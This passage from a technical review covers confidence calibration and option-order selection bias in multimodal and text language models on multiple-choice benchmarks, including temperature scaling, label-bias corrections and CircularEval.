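All three models were underconfident before fine-tuning. Afterwards, two had average confidence close to their accuracy, while LLaVA-13B was overconfident. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell for all three. On another image benchmark, however, it rose from 0.075 to 0.105 for LLaVA-7B and from 0.101 to 0.139 for LLaVA-13B.

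The models were much more overconfident on MMLU, a text-only benchmark. LLaVA-13B got 43.1% right with an average confidence of 73.9%. Vicuna-13B, the language model it builds on, got 41.4% right with an average confidence of 66.7%. Much of LLaVA's overconfidence was therefore present before it was trained on images.

Chen and colleagues also replaced images with accurate text descriptions. Before fine-tuning, the LLaVA models were much more confident when given the descriptions than when given the images, and fine-tuning greatly reduced the difference. Lower entropy after fine-tuning can therefore come partly from greater confidence in what the image contains.

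### Better calibration without much better ranking

Two other studies tried to improve calibration, using measures of confidence other than option probabilities. Both also measured whether confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

*Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (Du, Wang and colleagues, MICCAI 2025) presents a method for adjusting the confidence that models state in words. The method first warns the model that it will be punished for confident mistakes, then challenges its answer or asks for an explanation. A second, text-only model uses the exchange to assign a new confidence. The researchers tested the method on 1,179 closed-ended questions from three medical datasets.

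| Model | ECE, original | ECE, adjusted | AUROC, original | AUROC, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 44.3% | 26.2% | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 32.7% | 18.1% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Molmo-7B | 27.7% | 19.8% | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| MedVLM-R1 | 25.6% | 14.5% | 0.50 | 0.59 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) fell substantially, but the adjusted confidence was still poor at identifying errors. Lowering all of an overconfident model's confidence scores by the same amount would also reduce its ECE without making wrong answers easier to find.

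Du and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on medical examples may harm calibration, because LLaVA-Med had the highest original ECE. But MedVLM-R1, another medical model, had the lowest. Its developers used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, so the training method or the underlying models could explain the difference.

Du, Wang and colleagues presented *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. Their reinforcement learning method rewards confidence in right answers, penalises it in wrong ones, and rewards a drop in confidence when noise obscures important parts of the image. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,936 filtered questions and tested it on Math-Vision, a benchmark of visual mathematics problems.

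ECE fell only from 64.6% to 62.2%, while AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.59. Accuracy rose from 23.0% to 26.4%, which could by itself explain the lower ECE. The training had a clearer effect on sensitivity to damaged images. When noise covered important details, the confidence score fell by 1.39 points, compared with 0.32 before training. When a mosaic covered them, it fell by 0.86, whereas before training it had risen by 0.11.

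The score in this study averages log-probabilities over the entire response. It isn't a probability, so the ECE depends on the method used to convert it to a scale from 0 to 1. The drops can't be read as percentage-point changes in confidence.

### Repairing probabilities with one temperature

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to recalibrate option probabilities. An evaluator chooses the temperature that gives the lowest average log loss on labelled questions that are not part of the test.

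Suppose the logits on two-option questions always differ by 3, which gives the chosen option a probability of 95%, but the model is right only 73% of the time. A temperature of 3 reduces the difference to 1 and the probability to 73%, which matches the model's accuracy.

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) traces temperature scaling to Guo and colleagues and describes several other adjustments that leave the model unchanged. Platt scaling fits both a slope and a constant shift. Isotonic regression fits a curve that never decreases. Histogram binning replaces each score with a value fitted to its bin. Chen and colleagues found temperature scaling especially effective for models that started out poorly calibrated.

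In *Intern-Decision*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters to choose from fixed lists, using text and images as input. Their method applies a softmax only to the logits of the permitted labels, as the calculation for option entropy does. The fitted temperatures were 2.75, 2.10 and 1.99, so the original probabilities of all three models were too concentrated.

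On 111 difficult decisions, temperature scaling reduced the 4B model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.133 to 0.065, using a temperature fitted on other data. The model got 82 decisions right both before and after scaling, as expected, because a single temperature doesn't change which option ranks first.

They also tested the full set of option probabilities on 96 text cases with known correct probabilities. For example, if a question asks which side a fair die will show, the correct forecast is one-sixth for each side. A short program calculated the exact probabilities for dice, hidden states, card-like draws and other random processes.

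The 96 cases consist of 48 situations, each shown with its options in two orders. Scaling lowered the 4B model's expected ECE from 0.213 to 0.089 and its expected Brier score from 0.628 to 0.550. Both measures improved in all six question categories.

This Brier score adds the squared errors for every option, so its values aren't comparable with the version in the first section. If the model assigns option k a probability of pₖ and its true probability is qₖ, then:

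expected Brier score = Σ (pₖ − qₖ)² + 1 − Σ qₖ²

The second part, 1 − Σ qₖ², is unavoidable randomness. Even a perfect forecast for a fair die scores 0.83. Since scaling the model's probabilities doesn't change the true ones, the whole 0.078 improvement came from moving the forecasts closer to the true probabilities.

The probabilities also helped decide when to call a stronger model. Zhu and colleagues sent the 42 least confident of the 111 difficult decisions to a larger model, which raised the number of right answers from 82 to 97. The larger model alone got 99 right. Sending 42 decisions at random would be expected to give about 88 right answers, so low confidence identified many of the cases where the larger model helped. However, the benchmark had informed the model's development, and the researchers reported only one threshold.

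### What recalibration cannot fix

An adjustment that improves average calibration can make individual forecasts worse. One of the 96 cases is a version of the Monty Hall problem. A prize is behind one of three doors. After the player picks a door, a host who knows where the prize is opens another door with nothing behind it. The prize is behind the player's first choice with probability one-third and behind the other closed door with probability two-thirds.

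Before temperature scaling, the 4B model gave these doors 35% and 65%, very close to the correct values. After scaling, it gave them 42% and 58%. A temperature that corrects overconfidence on most questions makes the model underconfident where its probabilities were already right.

A model's overconfidence can vary widely between benchmarks. LLaVA-13B was overconfident by 9.5 points on MMBench but by 31 points on MMLU, so a temperature fitted on MMBench would probably leave it overconfident on MMLU. An evaluator therefore needs labelled questions that resemble those the system will answer.

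Temperature scaling also can't supply information that the original scores lack. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) gives an extreme example. The medical model MedGemma classified images of colorectal tissue and stated its confidence, which was never below 90% on the 8,003 calibration images. The researchers converted each confidence to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong, and divided it by a temperature.

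Raising the temperature lowers the log loss on wrong answers but increases it on right ones. Because MedGemma's log-odds added up to more over its wrong answers (16,336) than over its right ones (10,947), the average loss kept falling as the temperature rose, towards 0.693 nats, the loss of a constant 50% forecast. The fitting procedure stopped at 200 only because that was the highest temperature allowed. At this temperature, the most confident answer has a confidence of 52%. For option probabilities, the equivalent outcome is an almost even split on every question, with nearly the maximum entropy.

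Temperature scaling can improve ranking as well as calibration. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) found that one fitted temperature improved both in text-only question answering. They measured confidence over answers grouped by meaning.

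## Experiments that reorder, relabel or reword the options

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number, so it can't correct a preference for one option label. A model that gives A more probability on questions it can't answer will still do so after scaling. This selection bias affects accuracy and option entropy. Researchers measure it by changing the order, labels or wording of the options while keeping the question and the right answer the same.

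### Separating labels from positions

If an evaluator swaps the texts of two options, each text gets a new label and a new position, so if the answer changes, the evaluator can't tell whether the label or the position caused it. Other rearrangements change only the label or only the position, as a two-option list of birds shows.

| Change | List in the prompt | What changes for each text |
|---|---|---|
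| None | A. pintail, B. heron | Nothing |
| Swap the labels | B. pintail, A. heron | Label |
| Swap the whole lines | B. heron, A. pintail | Position |
| Swap the texts | A. heron, B. pintail | Label and position |

In *Unveiling Selection Biases*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested six text-only models in three ways, reversing all the labels, all the positions, or both. On MMLU, Gemini Pro changed its answer to 19% of the questions when only the labels changed, 32% when only the positions changed and 36% when both did. Position mattered more than label in 17 of 18 comparisons for Gemini Pro, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, but the three Llama 2 models followed no consistent pattern. The smallest Llama 2 model answered A to 57% of the questions in ARC, a school science benchmark, and never answered D.

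A model's preferences for certain positions and certain labels can also offset each other. On MMLU, GPT-3.5 changed 31% of its answers when only the positions changed but 29% when the labels changed as well. *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026), a test for multimodal models, includes a version that changes the labels without moving the options. In its reordering version, labels are tied to positions, so an option that moves also gets a new label.

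Earlier, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested how much order alone could change accuracy. They used the answer key to find the best and worst order for each question. Between these extremes, GPT-4's accuracy on a set of logic puzzles ranged from 84% to 97%. Across their tests of GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT, the gap ranged from 13 to about 75 percentage points. This gap is the share of questions that a model gets right in some orders and wrong in others, and no single rearrangement would change accuracy that much.

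They conjectured that order matters when a model is undecided between its top two or three options and a preference for certain positions determines its answer. They could test this only indirectly because they had no direct access to the models' confidence. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, had the option probabilities of 41 text-only models on 12 benchmarks. They rotated the options so that each text appeared once under each letter. The margin between the top two probabilities in the original order predicted which answers would change, with a median AUROC of 0.85. This result supports using the margin to predict whether an answer is stable, and it held even among questions that a model got wrong in every order.

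### Image questions at three levels of difficulty

For *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas (2025) built 63,894 questions about images of birds, dogs, aircraft, cars, food and wild species. Each question has one correct description and three wrong ones. For a yellow-headed blackbird, the wrong options describe unrelated things such as vehicles or food in the easy version, other birds in the medium version, and similar blackbirds in the hard version. In half the questions, the options include class names, such as the species or aircraft model. The correct answers are spread evenly over the four labels.

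The researchers tested four models with the labels listed from A to D and again from D to A. A model that prefers the letter A will choose it in both versions, while a model that prefers the first position will switch from A to D.

On hard bird questions without class names, LLaVA-v1.5-13B chose A nearly three times as often as A was correct. It did so wherever A appeared in the list, which suggests a preference for the label. On easy questions, the model's choices were balanced. InternVL2.5-8B favoured A only slightly on hard questions. Qwen2.5-VL-3B showed both label and position preferences. When the labels were reversed on hard questions, it favoured D, which then came first.

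The table gives accuracy with the labels running from A to D, followed by accuracy with the labels reversed.

| Question set | LLaVA-v1.5-13B | InternVL2.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs, easy, with names | 98.5% → 68.3% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 73.2% | 100% → 100% |
| Aircraft, medium, with names | 48.9% → 42.3% | 95.7% → 95.4% | 98.0% → 43.1% | 99.7% → 100% |
| Birds, hard, without names | 37.5% → 34.7% | 62.2% → 61.0% | 61.8% → 46.4% | 64.9% → 63.3% |
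| Wild species, hard, with names | 25.5% → 27.0% | 25.1% → 40.9% | 41.9% → 31.9% | 47.3% → 44.9% |

Accuracy can fail to reveal a strong label preference. LLaVA's accuracy on the hard bird questions fell by less than three points, because a model that always leans towards A gains and loses about as much in one version as in the other when the right answers are spread evenly across the labels.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues conclude that selection bias grows with difficulty. The models' choice frequencies support this, but the drops in accuracy don't follow the same pattern. Over the 12 question sets at each level, Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost an average of 18 points on easy questions, 25 on medium and 18 on hard. Accuracy on hard questions was lower to begin with, so it had less room to fall. The losses on easy questions are harder to explain, because the model had answered almost all of them correctly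 in the standard order. It may have struggled to match letters to texts when the letters were in reverse order, which is a different problem from being unsure about the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost at most 5.1 points on any set.

Labeling the options with numbers can avoid the choice between two tokens for each letter, described earlier, but it introduces new preferences. LLaVA preferred 1 where it had preferred A, and its accuracy on hard car questions without names fell from 40.4% with letters to 26.1% with numbers.

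### Shuffling six options in questions about films

In *Senses Wide Shut*, Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026) seem at first to have found much smaller effects. They tested eight open models that take video, audio and text, using questions about 500 film clips. Half the questions contain a false detail, such as a blue shirt where the film shows a maroon one. Options A to D are possible answers, while a model chooses E to reject the visual detail or F to reject the audio detail. The researchers compared this fixed order with three random shuffles of all six options.

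Shuffling the options changed average accuracy on the misleading visual and audio questions by at most 2 points for five of the eight models, and by 11 points for Qwen3-Omni. But those five models had little accuracy to lose, since they caught only 3% to 8% of the false details in the fixed order. Changes in opposite directions also offset each other in these averages.

| Model | False visual details caught, fixed → shuffled | False audio details caught, fixed → shuffled |
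|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 72.8% → 43.5% | 23.6% → 30.5% |
| Video-SALMONN-2 | 16.2% → 11.1% | 0% → 15.9% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 13.8% → 9.3% | 0.6% → 9.3% |

Shuffling the options raised Qwen3-Omni's accuracy on ordinary visual questions from 41% to 53%. In the fixed order, the model had chosen the rejection options at the end of the list too often, so some of its success at catching false visual details came from a preference for those positions or their letters. Shuffling changes both, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

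Position bias can also affect a model's score on text-only questions when the right answer is always in the same position. In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) identified the positions that Claude 3 Haiku chose least often on MMLU and put the right answers only there. The model's accuracy fell from 67% to 53%.

Newer models still change many answers when the order of the options changes. In the image tests in *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), general models gave the same answer across three random orders on 55% to 57% of questions, while models fine-tuned for making decisions did so on 66% to 80%. GPT-6 Luna had a strong position bias, yet its accuracy was only 1.1 to 1.5 points higher in the original order than in shuffled ones. A small change in accuracy therefore doesn't mean the individual answers, or their probabilities, are stable.

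### Removing the labels

Another way to isolate the effect of labels is to score the options without them. In *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 191 image questions, presenting the two or four options in every possible order. They scored either the option letters or the option texts, and each text's score was the average log-probability of its tokens.

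| Prompt | What the researchers scored | Average accuracy | Same answer in every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options with letters | Letters | 40.3% | 17.3% |
| Options with letters | Texts | 44.7% | 46.1% |
| Options without letters | Texts | 46.6% | 61.3% |

In one small model, much of the instability came from using letters, but almost 40% of the answers still depended on the order of the options without letters. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes Hanna and Feng's work on language models, in which two label-free methods did not reliably improve accuracy, while rotating the options often did.

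The position of the right answer can't explain all of the remaining changes in answers. In one question about a cartoon character on a clock, LLaVA switched from the right answer, "Mickey Mouse", to "Bugs Bunny" when the three wrong options changed places and "Mickey Mouse" stayed second in the list.

Cheng and colleagues trace this to how a language model processes a list. Each token has a position number, and its vector can draw only on earlier tokens, so "Bugs Bunny" can influence how the model represents "Mickey Mouse" only if it comes first. Using 75 four-option questions, they changed the model's calculations so that the position numbers and the tokens each vector could draw on both depended on the option texts instead of their order. The share of questions with the same answer in all 24 orders rose from 49% to 96%. Changing only the position numbers lowered the share from 49% to 20%,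 and changing only the available tokens lowered it to 27%. A preference for a position therefore comes partly from the other options around it.

### The wording of the options

Evaluators can also keep the labels and positions the same and change the option texts. For example, the bird and aircraft questions come in two versions, one with class names and one without. Adding the names raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on medium aircraft questions from 84.6% to 99.7%, but lowered LLaVA-v1.5-13B's score on medium bird questions from 91.8% to 62.7%. Names add information as well as words, so this comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of wording.

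The effect of a wrong option's position can also depend on its meaning. Jeong and colleagues moved the wrong option closest in meaning to the right answer, and Claude 3 Haiku's selection rate for it was 44% when it was next to the right answer and 33% when it was farther away. These rates must be shares of the model's mistakes, since it answered 67% of the questions correctly in both cases. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this shift among wrong options, but such a shift can change option entropy.

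Cho, So and Lee (2026), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, argue that the options can influence a language model's decision more than its understanding of the question does. They found that log-likelihood scores, with or without length adjustment, were vulnerable to superficial features of the options. Their alternative, Normalized Probability Shift by the Question, measures how much the question changes an option's probability. It stayed stable when they modified the options.

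Entropy can be low because one option is a familiar phrase, which can have a high probability whatever the question is. Suppose an option gets 70% with the question in the prompt and 68% without it. The entropy is fairly low, but almost all the apparent certainty comes from the options themselves. One extra run without the question would reveal this. Removing the question could also change how the model treats the options, so the comparison can indicate a problem but can't provide an exact correction.

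### How label bias changes entropy

Suppose an image contains no evidence about which of four options is right, but the model gives label A a logit 1.5 points higher than the others. A softmax then gives A 60% and each of the other options 13%. The entropy is 1.11 nats, below the maximum of 1.39 for an even split. The model looks partly sure only because it favors label A. If the right answers are spread evenly across the labels, the answers it gives 60% are right only 25% of the time.

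Such a bias distorts entropy most on questions the model can't answer, where entropy should be highest. A bonus of 3 points would lower it to 0.53 nats, the same as if the image favoured one option by 3 points. Entropy alone therefore can't be used to tell evidence from a preference for a letter.

Bias can raise entropy too. Suppose the image favours one option by 3 points and label A still has a bonus of 1.5. If the favoured option has label A, the bonus increases its lead and the entropy falls from 0.53 to 0.18 nats. If it has another label, the bonus reduces its lead over option A and the entropy rises to 0.76. The model has the same evidence in both cases, but a system with an entropy threshold of 0.5 nats would accept the first answer and send the second to a person.

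This kind of bias adds noise to a ranking by entropy. It can also make wrong answers look more certain than right ones, if the model often chooses its preferred label on questions it can't answer correctly. Whether this happens often enough to lower AUROC noticeably depends on the model. The reordering experiments above can't show whether it does, because they mostly report accuracy, choice frequencies or changed answers.

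### Averaging over different orders

If a preference attaches to labels or positions, showing each option under every label should balance it out. An evaluator can do this in three steps:

1. Run the model on several orders of the same question and take the option probabilities each time.
2. Map every probability from its label back to the option's text.
3. Average the probabilities for each text and compute the entropy of the averages.

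The second step is essential. Averaging by label would combine the probabilities of different answers.

For M orders, let pₘ(i) be the probability of text i in order m, and let p̄(i) be its average. The entropy of the average is −Σ p̄(i) ln p̄(i). Replacing the first p̄(i) with the average it represents turns this into the average over orders of −Σ pₘ(i) ln p̄(i). And since ln p̄(i) equals ln pₘ(i) minus ln(pₘ(i)/p̄(i)), each order's term splits in two:

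H(p̄) = average of H(pₘ) + average of KL(pₘ ‖ p̄)

When the option probabilities are averaged over different orders, the entropy of that average equals the average entropy of the separate orders plus the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of each order's probabilities from the average. The divergence measures how much the probabilities differ between orders. It can't be negative, so the entropy of the average is never lower than the average entropy.

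Suppose a model gives two option texts probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in one order, and 0.1 and 0.9 in the other. Each distribution has an entropy of 0.33 nats. Averaging them gives an even split with an entropy of 0.69 nats, of which 0.37 comes from disagreement between the orders. A model that gave 0.5 and 0.5 both times would also have 0.69 nats, but no disagreement. Reporting the average entropy within each order separately from the disagreement shows whether a model is uncertain in every order or confident in ways that depend on the order.

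An answer can be wrong even when disagreement is zero, because a model can give the same wrong text the same high probability in every order of the options. The identity has the same form as the earlier measure of ambiguity from clarified questions, and it can't separate ambiguity from ignorance either.

Small shifts in probability can change many answers. Cheng and colleagues tested LLaVA without labels on 75 questions and compared the option probabilities in each order with their average over all 24 orders. The typical difference amounted to moving about 8 percentage points of probability from some options to others. Yet the model changed its answer at least once on 51% of the questions, which suggests that its top options were often nearly tied.

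### Averaging probabilities or log-probabilities

Averaging probabilities doesn't always recover the entropy that the model would have without bias. Averaging log-probabilities can do better. If each label adds a fixed amount to the logit of its option, then over a full set of rotations every option text receives each label's amount once. The labels therefore shift every text's average log-probability equally, and applying a softmax to these averages removes the shift because softmax depends only on the differences between its inputs.

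This table continues the example of a 1.5-point bonus for A.

| Calculation | Image favours no option | Image favours one option by 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| No label bonus | 1.39 nats | 0.53 nats |
| Label bonus, single order | 1.11 nats | 0.18 or 0.76 nats |
| Average the probabilities over four rotations | 1.39 nats | 0.70 nats |
| Average the log-probabilities, then apply a softmax | 1.39 nats | 0.53 nats |

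Both methods give the right value when the image favours no option. When it favours one, averaging probabilities overstates the model's uncertainty, because some of the label bias remains as disagreement between the four rotations of the question. Averaging log-probabilities is exact here only because each label's bonus is the same in every rotation. Real biases can also change with the order of the options around a label, so neither method is certain to give a better entropy.

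Wei and colleagues used a variant of the second method that takes less computation. They ran GPT-3.5 on one order of the options and its reverse, multiplied each option text's two probabilities and chose the text with the largest product. Accuracy rose by 1.2 to 4.6 points across six benchmarks and three kinds of reversal.

Multiplying each option's probabilities from the two orders is fine for choosing an answer but distorts entropy. If both orders give probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the products are 0.49 and 0.09. Rescaled to add up to one, they become 0.84 and 0.16, and the entropy drops from 0.61 to 0.43 nats even though the two orders gave identical probabilities. Taking the square root of each product before rescaling, which is the same as averaging the two log-probabilities, avoids this.

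Reversing the options also removes only some label preferences. With four options, each text moves between A and D or between B and C. A preference that changes steadily from A to D cancels, but a preference for the two outer labels over the two inner ones doesn't. Ok and colleagues confirmed this by adding preferences of known shapes to models' stored logits. On real four-option data, about half of a typical label preference remained.

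Testing every rotation of a K-option question takes K runs, so ten options need ten runs, compared with about 3.6 million for every possible order. If the image comes before the options in the prompt, software can usually reuse the calculations for the image and redo only those for the options and what follows. But rotations keep most neighbouring pairs together, so they can miss effects like the one in the Mickey Mouse question.

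### Subtracting an estimated bias

Correcting the logits of a single run costs less than repeating every question. Atabuzzaman and colleagues estimate a model's bias in two ways. They average its label probabilities over questions with no meaningful content, and again over a random 10% of the real questions. They subtract the mean from each set of four values, so that each adds up to zero, and average the two sets to get a bias vector B. The corrected logits are:

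L′ = L − a × B

a = α ÷ (1 + exp(c − τ))

Here c is the highest logit minus the mean logit, and the default settings are α = 1 and τ = 2. When the highest logit is far above the mean, c is large and the correction is weak, so confident answers change little.

The method subtracts differences between probabilities from logits, which are on a different scale, so it can undercorrect even if it measures the bias perfectly. In the example with an uninformative image, A's probability is 0.60 and the others' are 0.13 each, so the measured bias B would be 0.47 higher for A than for the others. Multiplying this difference by the factor a, which is 0.71, reduces A's 1.5-point logit advantage by only 0.33. The entropy rises from 1.11 to 1.22 nats, whereas removing the bias completely would raise it to 1.39. With the default settings, the method can never change the logit gap between two labels by more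 than 0.88 points.

Even so, LLaVA-v1.5-13B's accuracy on medium questions with names rose from 45.0% to 66.3% for dogs and from 48.9% to 67.7% for aircraft. For many of these questions, the model must have given its top options similar probabilities. On the hard bird questions, where it had chosen A so often, accuracy rose only from 37.5% to 38.6%, because removing the bias didn't give the model the knowledge it lacked. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 1.8.

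Dividing each label's probability by the model's general preference for that label corrects for the preference on the right scale. In the example, dividing 0.60 and 0.13 by themselves makes all four options equal and restores the entropy to its maximum of 1.39 nats. Wei and colleagues estimated the preference from how often GPT-3.5 chose each label on about 200 validation questions, and accuracy rose by up to 9.7 points. This estimate would fail for a label that a model never chooses, such as D for Llama 2 7B on ARC, because the correction would divide by zero.

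Both approaches can remove real information if they estimate bias from questions whose right answers are unevenly spread across the options. If 40% of the right answers are C, a good model should choose C more often. Atabuzzaman and colleagues avoided this by balancing the answer positions.

Ok and colleagues compared the two kinds of remedy on text-only models. One was PriDe, an established method that estimates label preferences from reorderings of 5% of the questions and divides them out. The other multiplied the probabilities obtained with the options in one order and in the reverse order. They moved all the right answers to one letter, then to the next, and so on, and measured how much accuracy varied between letters.

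| Method | Accuracy range between letters | Change in accuracy | Change in share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 points | | |
| Dividing by the label preference | 9.6 points | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Multiplying an order and its reverse | 8.2 points | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| Dividing, then multiplying | 5.3 points | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

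Dividing changed which letters the unstable answers favoured but left almost as many answers unstable. Multiplying removed about a third of the unstable answers, but the number of questions it settled on a wrong answer exceeded the net gain in correct answers. This can make an uncertainty score less useful, because an answer that changes with the order of the options at least gives a visible warning.

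### CircularEval and the cost of each remedy

*MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) introduced CircularEval, which counts a question as correct only if a model answers it correctly in every rotation of the options. In the paper's example, an image shows four apples and the options are 4, 3, 2 and 1. The model picks "4" in three rotations but a wrong number in the fourth, so it gets no credit. A random guesser would pass a four-option question once in 256 attempts instead of once in four.

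When a question counted as correct only if the model answered it correctly in every rotation of the options, accuracy fell from 73.7% to 62.5% for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, from 85.1% to 74.3% for GPT-4V and from 36.7% to 2.6% for OpenFlamingo v2. The gap between the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-v1.5 widened from 2.1 to 4.7 points. This test guards against lucky guesses, but it is stricter than ordinary accuracy with the bias from option order removed. A model with an independent 90% chance of being right in each of four rotations would pass only 66% of the time.

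CircularEval gives a pass or a fail, so it doesn't provide an entropy over the options. An evaluator could average the option probabilities from the same runs, but only if it completes all of them. Liu and colleagues stop at the first wrong answer to save computation.

Cheng and colleagues changed the model so that one run would be enough. Their method gives all options the same starting position number and stops them from drawing on one another. On the 75 diagnostic questions, it raised the share of stable answers from 49% to 93%, and to 100% with more precise arithmetic. It also cut the typical shift in option probabilities to about a tenth. In wider tests, which also reordered images and examples, the method made answers more stable in all 24 combinations of model and task but lowered average accuracy in 18. The researchers then retrained part of each model to recover accuracy.

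| Remedy | Runs for each K-option question | Provides probabilities for entropy? | What the studies measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating the options and averaging | K | Yes | Accuracy |
| Multiplying an order and its reverse | 2 | Yes, after taking square roots | Accuracy (Wei and colleagues); accuracy and stability (Ok and colleagues) |
| Subtracting a bias vector | 1, plus runs to estimate the bias | Yes | Accuracy |
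| Dividing by label preferences | 1, plus runs to estimate them | Yes | Accuracy (Wei and colleagues); accuracy and stability (Ok and colleagues) |
| CircularEval | Up to K | No | Accuracy |
| Changing how the model reads the list | 1, plus retraining | Yes | Accuracy, stability and shifts in probability |

A correction can raise accuracy without making entropy better at flagging errors. An evaluator can test whether entropy has improved by computing its AUROC and calibration on the same questions before and after the correction. The correction can also change which answers are wrong, so it helps to repeat the AUROC comparison with the original answers held fixed.

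## Experiments that remove the right answer or change the image

Reordering or relabelling the options doesn't change the evidence for any answer, so a good uncertainty score should stay about the same. Other experiments do change the evidence, or add a false hint about it, to test whether the score responds as it should.

| Change | What stays the same | What a good uncertainty score should do |
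|---|---|---|
| Put "none of the above" in place of the right answer | Image, question, wrong options | Rise, unless the model confidently rejects the whole list |
| Replace the image with noise | Question, options | Rise, unless the model confidently rejects the whole list |
| Add a close-up or another view | Question, options | Fall if the new view helps the model answer correctly |
| Show something unexpected in the image | Question | Still be higher for wrong answers than for right ones |
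| Add a false hint | Image, question, options | Rise if the model gives way to the hint |

### Taking away the right answer

Fazla and colleagues made two new versions of their medical image questions. One adds the option "None of the options is correct" and keeps the right answer. The other replaces the right answer with this option, which then becomes correct.

Adding the option lowered the 12 models' accuracy by 0.4 to 6.8 percentage points but barely affected calibration. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the chosen-label score, which is the negative log-probability of the label the model picked, changed by −3.0 to +4.7 points. Replacing the right answer with the option lowered accuracy by 12.3 to 32.7 points and raised the ECE by 12.0 to 38.7 points.

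| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, option added | Accuracy, right answer replaced | Change in ECE, option added | Change in ECE, right answer replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 37.2% | 35.6% | 6.4% | −1.2 | +27.2 |
| Molmo-7B | 33.9% | 33.5% | 1.6% | +3.4 | +38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.0% | 40.2% | 31.4% | +2.5 | +12.1 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 43.0% | 36.5% | 30.7% | +3.7 | +12.0 |

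GPT-4.1-Mini's ECE rose by almost exactly as much as its accuracy fell, as happens when an overconfident model becomes less accurate but no less confident. Replacing the right answer lowered the average chosen-label uncertainty for four of the 12 models, left it unchanged for one, and raised it only slightly for the other seven.

The study's closest measure to option entropy is the entropy of the options chosen in repeated samples. For 10 of the 12 models, it rose more when an option was added and the right answer stayed available than when the right answer was replaced. GPT-4.1-Mini's rose by 22.3 points in the first case and 0.7 in the second. This is partly because adding an option raises the maximum entropy, whereas replacing one doesn't. A system with a fixed threshold on raw entropy would therefore flag more questions when the right answer is still available, which is the less harmful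 case.

### Why uncertainty didn't rise

Option probabilities are normalized over the listed options, so removing the right answer redistributes its probability among the rest, which can raise or lower the entropy. Suppose a model gives the right answer 95% and the wrong ones 3%, 1% and 1%. If the right answer is removed and the logits of the other three don't change, their probabilities become 60%, 20% and 20%, and the entropy rises from 0.25 to 0.95 nats. Now suppose the model splits most of its probability between two answers, giving the right one 60% and the others 36%, 2% and 2%. Removing the right answer changes the others to 90%, 5% and 5%, so the entropy falls from 0.83 to 0.39 nats and the model becomes confident in a wrong answer.

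This calculation assumes that the "none" option gets almost no probability, which seems close to true for most of the models. "None" is always correct in the replacement test, so a model's accuracy is also the share of questions on which it chose "none". Each question has at most five options, so random guessing would choose "none" at least 20% of the time. Ten of the 12 models chose it less than 18% of the time, so they must have been biased against it. Perhaps "none" was rarely the right answer in their training data, or perhaps it looks less like an answer than a diagnosis does because it is a statement about the list.

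The replacement test also made the chosen-label score worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Adding the reported changes to the original AUROC values gives a result below 0.5 for eight of the 12 models. These models tended to be less certain when they correctly chose "none" than when they chose a wrong diagnosis. If a hospital sent uncertain answers to a radiologist, the radiologist would check many of the correct rejections while more of the errors went unchecked.

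### Predicting which answers will change

Uncertainty was more useful when measured before the change than after it. Fazla and colleagues took the questions a model had originally answered correctly and tested whether its original uncertainty predicted which answers would become wrong. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the chosen-label score had an AUROC of 0.80 when they added the "none" option and 0.65 when that option replaced the right answer. For GPT-4.1-Mini, the values were 0.77 and 0.63.

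| Test | Lowest AUROC of the 12 models | Highest AUROC of the 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| "None" option added | 0.67 (MedGemma-27B) | 0.87 (Molmo-72B) |
| "None" option replaces the right answer | 0.58 (LLaVA-v1.6-7B) | 0.77 (Molmo-72B) |

The result for the added option fits the earlier finding that a small margin predicts which answers will change when the options are reordered. A new option can more easily overtake a right answer that was only slightly ahead. Replacing the right answer is a harder test because the result also depends on how readily the model chooses "none". A model that was confident in the right answer presumably had stronger evidence against the other options, which could explain why its original confidence is still predictive.

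The score can therefore predict that an answer is fragile, yet fail to rise once the answer is wrong. Fazla and colleagues don't consider the predictions reliable enough to use on individual answers. An evaluator could still use the original uncertainty to choose which questions to test further.

### Rejecting the whole list

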